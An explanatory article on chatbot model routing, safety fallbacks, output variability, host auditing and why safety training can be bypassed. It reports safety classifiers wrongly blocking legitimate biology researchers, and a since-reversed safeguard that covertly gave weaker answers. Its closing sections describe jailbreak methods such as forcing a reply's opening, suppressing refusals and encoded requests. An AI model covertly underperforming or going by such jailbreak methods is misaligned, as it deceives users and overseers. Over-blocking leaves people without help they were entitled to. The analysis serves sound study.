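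Cost probably mattered too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on many users not noticing which model they had. Speed and cost would both have favoured the same decision, so the public evidence can't show which mattered more. The extra cost C in the earlier rule includes waiting time, because a better answer is of little use to someone who has already closed the app. OpenAI seems to have underestimated this part of C.

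Most free users probably went back to fast answers, since fewer than 1% had used reasoning before the router. They now had to recognise hard questions themselves, though their answers were not necessarily worse than in August, because GPT-5.2 Instant was a newer model. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers and said it might restore it for free users once the technology improved.

### Choosing a model now

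By the time of GPT-5.5, subscribers who still had automatic switching could turn it on or off, and TechRadar reported that it was on by default. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro as well.

Most users now choose the level of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can use the first three, while the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans can include all five. When a user selects GPT-6, the model GPT-6 Sol handles the first four levels and GPT-6 Astra handles Pro. GPT-6.2 is replacing Sol at those four levels as it reaches more accounts.

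This is close to OpenAI's plan, announced at the GPT-5 launch, to combine fast answers and reasoning in a single model. Switching from Instant to High no longer means using a model with different knowledge. But the user now has to judge how much thought a question needs, and may be no better at it than the router was. Waiting may be less of a problem, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 can begin an answer while it continues to reason, then add to it.

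Free and Go users have a fast default and a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which model they use. Its help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna for both, but its release note of 7 October says these plans use GPT-6 Luna. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors than Instant. If the claim is right, the better default model may matter more to free users than the loss of the router.

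ChatGPT still switches automatically in some cases. On the Business plan, it can add reasoning while a user has Instant selected, which may use up their reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically get GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level, an older model at a lower setting. OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September but kept the ability to move a conversation to another model for safety reasons.

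## Requests moved to another model for safety reasons

The routers described so far pick a model by how hard a question looks. A system can also switch models based on a request's topic, to prevent harm. OpenAI began testing this kind of switch in ChatGPT in September 2025, and Anthropic relied on it in June 2026 to release its most capable model to the public.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

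On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better. The switch was meant to give a vulnerable user a more careful answer, even if it took longer.

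By 28 September the test was under way. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT did not announce these switches. The Decoder reported on a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The review was one person's work, though other users reported similar results.

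Many paying subscribers were furious. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Subscribers could not turn the switching off. Some felt the system treated ordinary storytelling as risky, because even harmless romantic language could change how ChatGPT behaved, as The Decoder reported in another article.

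OpenAI had a good reason to switch models for someone in crisis, but little reason not to disclose it. A badly worded notice could make things worse, since few people want a chatbot to tell them they seem unstable. But a small label with the model's name would have avoided this and still shown users that their choice of model no longer applied.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%, which should have reduced the need to switch models. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o, the model many of the protesters wanted to keep, from ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*.

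### How Claude's fallback works

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and temporarily suspended it later that month, as the section on measuring jailbreaks describes. Safety classifiers check every request to Fable, and when one flags a request, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic does this because it regards Fable's ability in the flagged subjects as the danger, whereas OpenAI had moved people to a model it considered better for the conversation.

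The table shows the arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1 in autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*. The last column covers requests that a classifier blocks before Fable writes anything.

| Subject | Examples | Who answers | Charge for the blocked request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Opus 4.8 | None |
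| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 | Normal rate |
| Extraction of reasoning | Asking for the model's reasoning word for word | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended replacement for developers | Normal rate |
| Building frontier AI models | Large-scale training systems, AI chip design | An Opus model | Normal rate |

The third row concerns *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. A model's written-out reasoning is especially useful for this. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

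The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memory, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes an extreme case, which Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reported on launch day. The biology classifier fired in six sessions in a row when he had typed only "hello". He concluded that it was reacting to text that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends with every request. In his case, that text included the names of connected disease databases. This is one user's diagnosis, but it fits Anthropic's description of what the classifiers read.

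In the apps, Claude reruns the flagged request on Opus in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The model menu then stays on Opus until the user changes it. Switching back to Fable may cause another fallback because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Editing that message often helps. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to another model.

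Developers who use Claude through its API, the interface for other programs, get no fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request returns the status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block came before any output, the response contains no text, so a program that checks only for error codes could show its users a blank answer.

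Developers can ask Anthropic's server to retry blocked requests on the model it recommends, or they can name up to three replacements. The response includes the name of the model that answered. The server keeps a record of the switch for about an hour and usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement. If the answer appears on screen as the model writes it, a classifier can interrupt partway through. The replacement then continues from the text already written, so a single answer can come from two models.

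Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output and discounted the cost of resending a long conversation to Opus. Anthropic kept the discount but now charges for these blocks in every subject except cybersecurity, to discourage large-scale attempts to bypass the classifiers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology request of 100,000 tokens costs $1 even if it is blocked before any output, and the Opus answer costs extra. If a classifier interrupts an answer in any of the four subjects, Anthropic charges for the input and the text written so far.

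### Why "under 5% of sessions" tells a biologist little

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions had nothing to do with biology or security, so this average mainly reflects people the classifiers were unlikely to affect.

If the classifiers flag 27 of 30 biology research sessions and 13 of 970 other sessions, the overall flag rate is 4%, but the rate is 90% for biology research and about 1.3% for everything else. These numbers are invented, but 90% is plausible for June, since Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On its help page, Anthropic still warns people who use Fable for cybersecurity to expect "high fallback rates".

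A share of sessions also differs from a share of answers, because a session with one flagged message counts once whether Opus then writes one reply or fifty.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In tests across Anthropic's products, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People should now be switched to another model far less often when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology homework, and health workers should get more help with clinical tasks.

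Professional researchers gained much less. Requests that Anthropic considers *dual-use*, meaning they could serve beneficial or harmful work, still go to Opus 5. These include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. A virologist's requests may be rerouted almost as often as before, even though total rerouting fell by 85%. Legitimate research organisations can now apply to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program for access with looser biology safeguards.

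Anthropic's way of counting false positives can understate how often legitimate requests are blocked. Anthropic says it charges for biology blocks because biology is one of the subjects with the lowest false positive rates. But its classifier is supposed to flag dual-use requests, so when a legitimate vaccine researcher's request goes to Opus, Anthropic may count that as a correct result. In the ordinary sense of the term it is a false positive, and the researcher is charged for it.

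The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't give a rate.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Fable would answer these requests, but less capably than it could. Anthropic had described the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, but it would "not be visible to the user" in operation, according to the original text, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Fable would also "not fall back to a different model".

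Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or giving the model a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. In a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) added to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June.

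Some accounts confuse this safeguard with the others. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, but the original system card said Fable would not switch models in those cases. Hyrax claims that Claude Code also hid its switches to Opus for cybersecurity and biology requests. However, Anthropic's launch post promised to tell users about every such switch, and Goldman reported that these restrictions came with a visible notification. Some product may have failed to show the notice, but Hyrax, which sells automated code review, provides no test demonstrating this.

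Developers had slightly more reason to be confused. In their launch-day guide, Bricken and colleagues called one kind of retry "invisible" because a streamed answer carried no marker if the block came before the first word, although the final record still named the model that had answered. Anthropic's current documentation shows a marker in this case too.

Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one, rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard therefore has to block a wider range of requests, which means more false positives, and Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken blocks after the change. But false positives do more damage when the safeguard is hidden. Someone whose harmless request gets a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to reword it, try another model or complain, so Anthropic would also have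 trouble finding out about its errors. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that Codex, the company's programming tool, may send suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2. Codex also lacked notifications of these switches, which OpenAI was still planning to add, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

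### What "with fallback" means in a benchmark score

When a tester runs Fable on a benchmark, the classifiers may flag some of the questions. The label "with fallback" means that an Opus model answered those questions and that its answers count towards the score. If f is the share of questions flagged, F is Fable's score on the others and O is Opus's score on the flagged ones, then

score with fallback = (1 − f) × F + f × O

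Suppose the classifiers flag 10% of the questions, Fable gets 80% of the rest right, and Opus gets 60% of the flagged ones right. With fallback to Opus, the score is 72% + 6% = 78%. Without fallback, it is 72%, because every refusal counts as a failure. Neither score measures how well Fable would have done on the flagged questions.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable's classifiers prevented it from making any progress on a set of attack tasks when fallback was switched off. With fallback on, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those classifiers, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development.

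On a general benchmark, the label probably matters less. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. If the classifiers flagged few of the questions, nearly all of that lead comes from Fable's own answers. The 5% average for sessions is a poor estimate of the share of benchmark questions flagged, because benchmarks contain more hard technical tasks than ordinary use does. Hyrax cites an outside analysis that found the classifier fired in 20.9% of trials in one of Anthropic's benchmark runs, although that figure is third-hand.

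The score with fallback is the right one for someone choosing a chatbot, since it reflects what the app delivers. A developer who has not set up fallback will get the lower score. Researchers measuring Fable's own abilities need a record of which model answered each question. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, added this record to Inspect, its testing software. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal without fallback typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a genuine failure.

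### Whether a weaker answer is better than a refusal

Anthropic calls an Opus answer "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is probably true for most people. Opus 4.8 was the second-best model on Artificial Analysis' index when Fable 5 came out, and a biologist whose request went to Opus in June was no worse off than the week before. Fallback also makes false positives less harmful, which let Anthropic launch with very broad classifiers. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everybody.

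The argument is weaker when a user can't easily judge the answer. After a refusal, a security engineer knows to look for help elsewhere. But if Opus checks the code and finds no vulnerability, the engineer may stop looking, even though Fable might have found one. The label helps only if the engineer notices it and knows how much weaker Opus is at this task.

Fallback also affects requests that weren't flagged. A researcher who asks one question about a virus and then moves on to statistics will keep getting Opus's weaker answers, with no safety benefit, because the menu doesn't switch back by itself.

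The problem is more serious in automated work, where several copies of a model may share a task and nobody reads the notices. Bricken and colleagues explain that when the classifier blocks a request, only the copy that made it moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable. If the developer's logs list only the model the program requested, the logs will show Fable for work that Opus did. Hyrax points out that the switch could also break a company's rules if the company had approved only one model for the job. For such work, stopping the program at a refusal may be better than getting an answer from another model, and Inspect has an option to do so.

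## Different answers from a model with the same name

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question even when no router or fallback has switched the model. Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, and some from rounding in the server's arithmetic. Software faults and unannounced changes can also alter the answers while the model keeps its name.

### Randomness in choosing words

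A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, they become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. As T approaches 0, the more likely token's share approaches 100%, so at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token.

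At ordinary temperatures, a model that gives two answers similar probabilities will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 claims was true, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Sampling would produce this split if the two answers were about equally likely, though a switch between models could too. The "D" exaggerates how often ChatGPT was wrong. It was right about 80% of the time, which the researchers rescaled to 60% because random guessing would get half the claims right.

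### Why answers vary at temperature zero

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should make its output repeatable. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the tokens' probabilities.

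*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues against the common explanation that a language model's answers vary because the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. In its example, the same matrix multiplication is run 1,000 times on one graphics chip, and the results are identical to the last bit.

The company traces the variation to *batching*, in which a server processes requests from many users together to save time. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several processors that would otherwise be idle, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user can't control it.

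To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct. The two continuations were probably almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model chose. The model then predicted the rest of the answer from different text.

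The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software and 55 seconds on the first version of the fix. Better code for attention reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code, so it may shrink.

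Most chatbot users would gain little if identical requests always produced identical answers, because a model that is most likely to give a wrong date would give that date every time. Developers would gain more, because any difference between answers would show that something in the system had changed.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

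| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Probable tokens dropped | 25–26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The wrong servers were set up for a longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing a window of one million tokens for Sonnet 4, and a routing error sent some short requests to those servers, regardless of how hard the question looked. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers caused many more short requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.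 The post-mortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of messages that were misrouted, because each person sends many messages. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independently routed messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

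The messages weren't independent, though, because routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to receive the follow-up messages too. One person could therefore get poor answers throughout a long conversation while a colleague got none. The share of misrouted requests also varied widely by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

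The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration on Google's TPU chips, one of the three types of chip that run Claude. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Before sampling, Claude's software keeps only the most probable tokens, typically up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. On TPUs, it has to compare probabilities across many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had already added a workaround for this in December 2024.

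In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

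Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries changes on a small group first, but its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The routing fault was also small, which made it hard to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a 500-question test with a score of around 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.8 points.

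User complaints were less helpful than they should have been because the symptoms differed between platforms and did not suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

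The company also denied a common suspicion, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Its detailed account makes this credible, although outsiders can't verify it. Server load does change individual answers through batching, as the Feynman test shows, but that is no reason to expect worse answers on average.

### Changes around an unchanged model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another decline with three causes, all of them changes to Claude Code and two related products. This time the servers running the models worked normally, and developers who used Claude through the API were unaffected.

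On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued its work with less and less record of why it had started. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

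On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both later scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Testing failed partly because many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. The post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but InfoQ considers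 the symptoms a close match.

Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This claim is narrow, because a deliberate product decision can make answers worse without changing the model. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results, but the company made it the default in exchange for speed. A notice told users about the change, and they could switch back, but most kept the default, so many people got slightly worse answers from the same model.

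### Names, versions and outside hosts

A company can also update the model itself without renaming it, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it changed ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better. Developers can sometimes avoid this by requesting a dated version, such as the Qwen model in the Feynman test, whose full name ends in 2507 for July 2025. But the date identifies only the weights, not the software that runs them, so answers can still change, as Claude's did during the faults of August 2025.

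Anyone can download the weights of an open model and sell access to it, possibly after changing it. A host can save money through *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely, using fewer bits. It might also train the model further or add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that researchers often run benchmarks through such hosts, so a degraded copy could lower the original model's published score.

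Their test compares answers from a host with answers from the original weights. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both, then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. The distance between the two sources is

distance = match within the original + match within the host − 2 × match between them

Suppose two answers from the original model match at 30% of positions on average, two from the host match at 34%, and one from each match at 27%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. If the host were running the original model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

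The distance is rarely exactly zero, even between two sets of answers from the same model, because answers vary at random. The tester therefore repeats the calculation many times with both sets taken from the original model to see how large a distance can arise by chance. In trials on models with known quantisation or watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

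Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta, in the summer of 2024. They accepted a match with either the 16-bit or the full-precision weights, and they failed a service only if the test rejected it in at least half of ten repeats. Eleven failed on at least one kind of text:

| Host | Services tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
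| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The threshold allowed a false alarm about 1% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain 11 failures. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection to Together and states that nobody shared the results with any host before publication.

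One of Perplexity's copies of Llama differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The copy's answers resembled one another more than the original's did, which suggests altered sampling, but the test can't identify the cause. Failing the test doesn't prove that a copy is worse. Copies that were further from the original tended to differ more from it in accuracy on programming tasks, but the relationship was only moderate. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output.

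Each audit costs less than a dollar, so customers can run the test themselves. But it would be poor at finding a fault like Anthropic's, because if 0.8% of requests go wrong, a sample of 250 answers will contain only about two bad ones. Outsiders also don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude, so they can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. That comparison can reveal a change, but not whether the service was running the model correctly to begin with.

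*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method from Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, an auditor takes one answer from the host and typically 100 from a trusted local copy, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the host's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Like the test by Gao and colleagues, this checks only the overall pattern of answers. An alternative is to fix the *seed*, the number that determines the software's random choices. An auditor who knows it can compare the host's tokens with the ones the original model should have picked, although rounding will still cause some mismatches.

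Audits usually test a model through an API, and the app may behave differently because it has its own instructions and tools. This difference became part of a dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers to questions about voting. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the API tests. The nonprofit replied that it had also tested Claude through the web interface and found similar results. That weakens the objection in this case, but the API and the web interface could still give different answers on other subjects.

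### The same questions every day for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July. One answer per question per day would give about 70 answers to each question from each chatbot, or about 7,700 in total. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

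The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Until then 2022 had been correct, so this looks like the interference between old and new facts that training can cause.

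Full Fact's design can't separate the causes of such changes. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot during the ten weeks. A single replacement can't make an answer alternate between right and wrong, but sampling or day-to-day differences in search results can. An earlier Full Fact trial, which recorded 39 major errors in five months, shows how much web content can affect answers. Full Fact's staff asked chatbots about a false claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing the new article, while others kept giving wrong ones.

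A stable answer could still be wrong. Several chatbots gave one rule for the whole of the United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Asking again might not expose that kind of mistake.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the chatbots' answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave an asylum support rate as £8.86 a week, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

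Morris wants AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. That should prevent answers like DeepSeek's but would not catch every error. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for the migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. As TRT Haber explains, it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

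## Why safety training can be bypassed

Randomness can make a chatbot give the wrong year for a football trophy one day and the right year the next, and it can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Attackers can also bypass safety training deliberately, because the training changes how a model responds to harmful requests without removing the knowledge behind a harmful answer. They only have to find a request that the training doesn't cover.

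### What safety training changes

Developers first train the model on harmful requests paired with good replies, then use reinforcement learning to reward the good replies it writes itself. Neither step deletes what the model learned about chemistry or computer security in pretraining, and much of that knowledge is useful to students, doctors and engineers.

Under OpenAI's older comply-or-refuse training, whether a model answered a request could depend on how the request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same dangerous technical information. The o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

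Safe completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the content of the answer. The model first learns from examples to answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader then scores each answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

With invented scores, four answers to the same risky question might earn these rewards:

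| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| A general explanation without that detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The safe explanation gets the highest reward. The borderline one still gets more than a bare refusal does, so the reward discourages mild violations without ruling them out.

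OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many ways, OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, the safe-completions method improved safety on dual-use requests but made little difference on malicious ones, and safety declined slightly on those about illicit activity. Much of GPT-5's gain on malicious requests may therefore have come from other changes, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models also learn the method better.

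The failures became less serious too. OpenAI's grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They also chose GPT-5's answer as the more helpful one more often than o3's.

Most ChatGPT users don't keep rewriting a request until it works, so these results are weak evidence about determined attackers. SC Media reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. Safe completions seem to have helped mainly with requests whose purpose is unclear.

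### Competing objectives

Researchers still use two explanations for jailbreaks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). One is *competing objectives*. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would disobey an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

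The researchers tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Without an attack, one request succeeded. One attack told the model to begin its reply in a way that made a refusal unlikely to follow, and it worked on seven requests. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, it worked on two. Another attack restricted the language the model could use to refuse. It worked on eight requests, but on none when the instructions were reversed. The numbers are small, but the comparisons suggest that the conflict itself made the attacks work, since the altered prompts were just as long and strange.

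If this explanation is right, a larger model trained towards the same aims will have the same weakness. Safe completions reduce the conflict by rewarding helpfulness only when the answer is safe, but they don't remove the tendency to continue text plausibly, which comes from pretraining. NeuralTrust and Tenable still reported jailbreaks within a day of GPT-5's release, though it isn't clear from their demonstrations which weakness they exploited. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution might require building human values into pretraining.

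### Mismatched generalisation

The other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers almost every kind of text, while safety training covers far less, so a model may understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example uses requests written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them, and 91% of its results were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. Its greater ability had created a new weakness, although it resisted role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. If this explanation is right, any new skill can create a weakness that lasts until safety training covers it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

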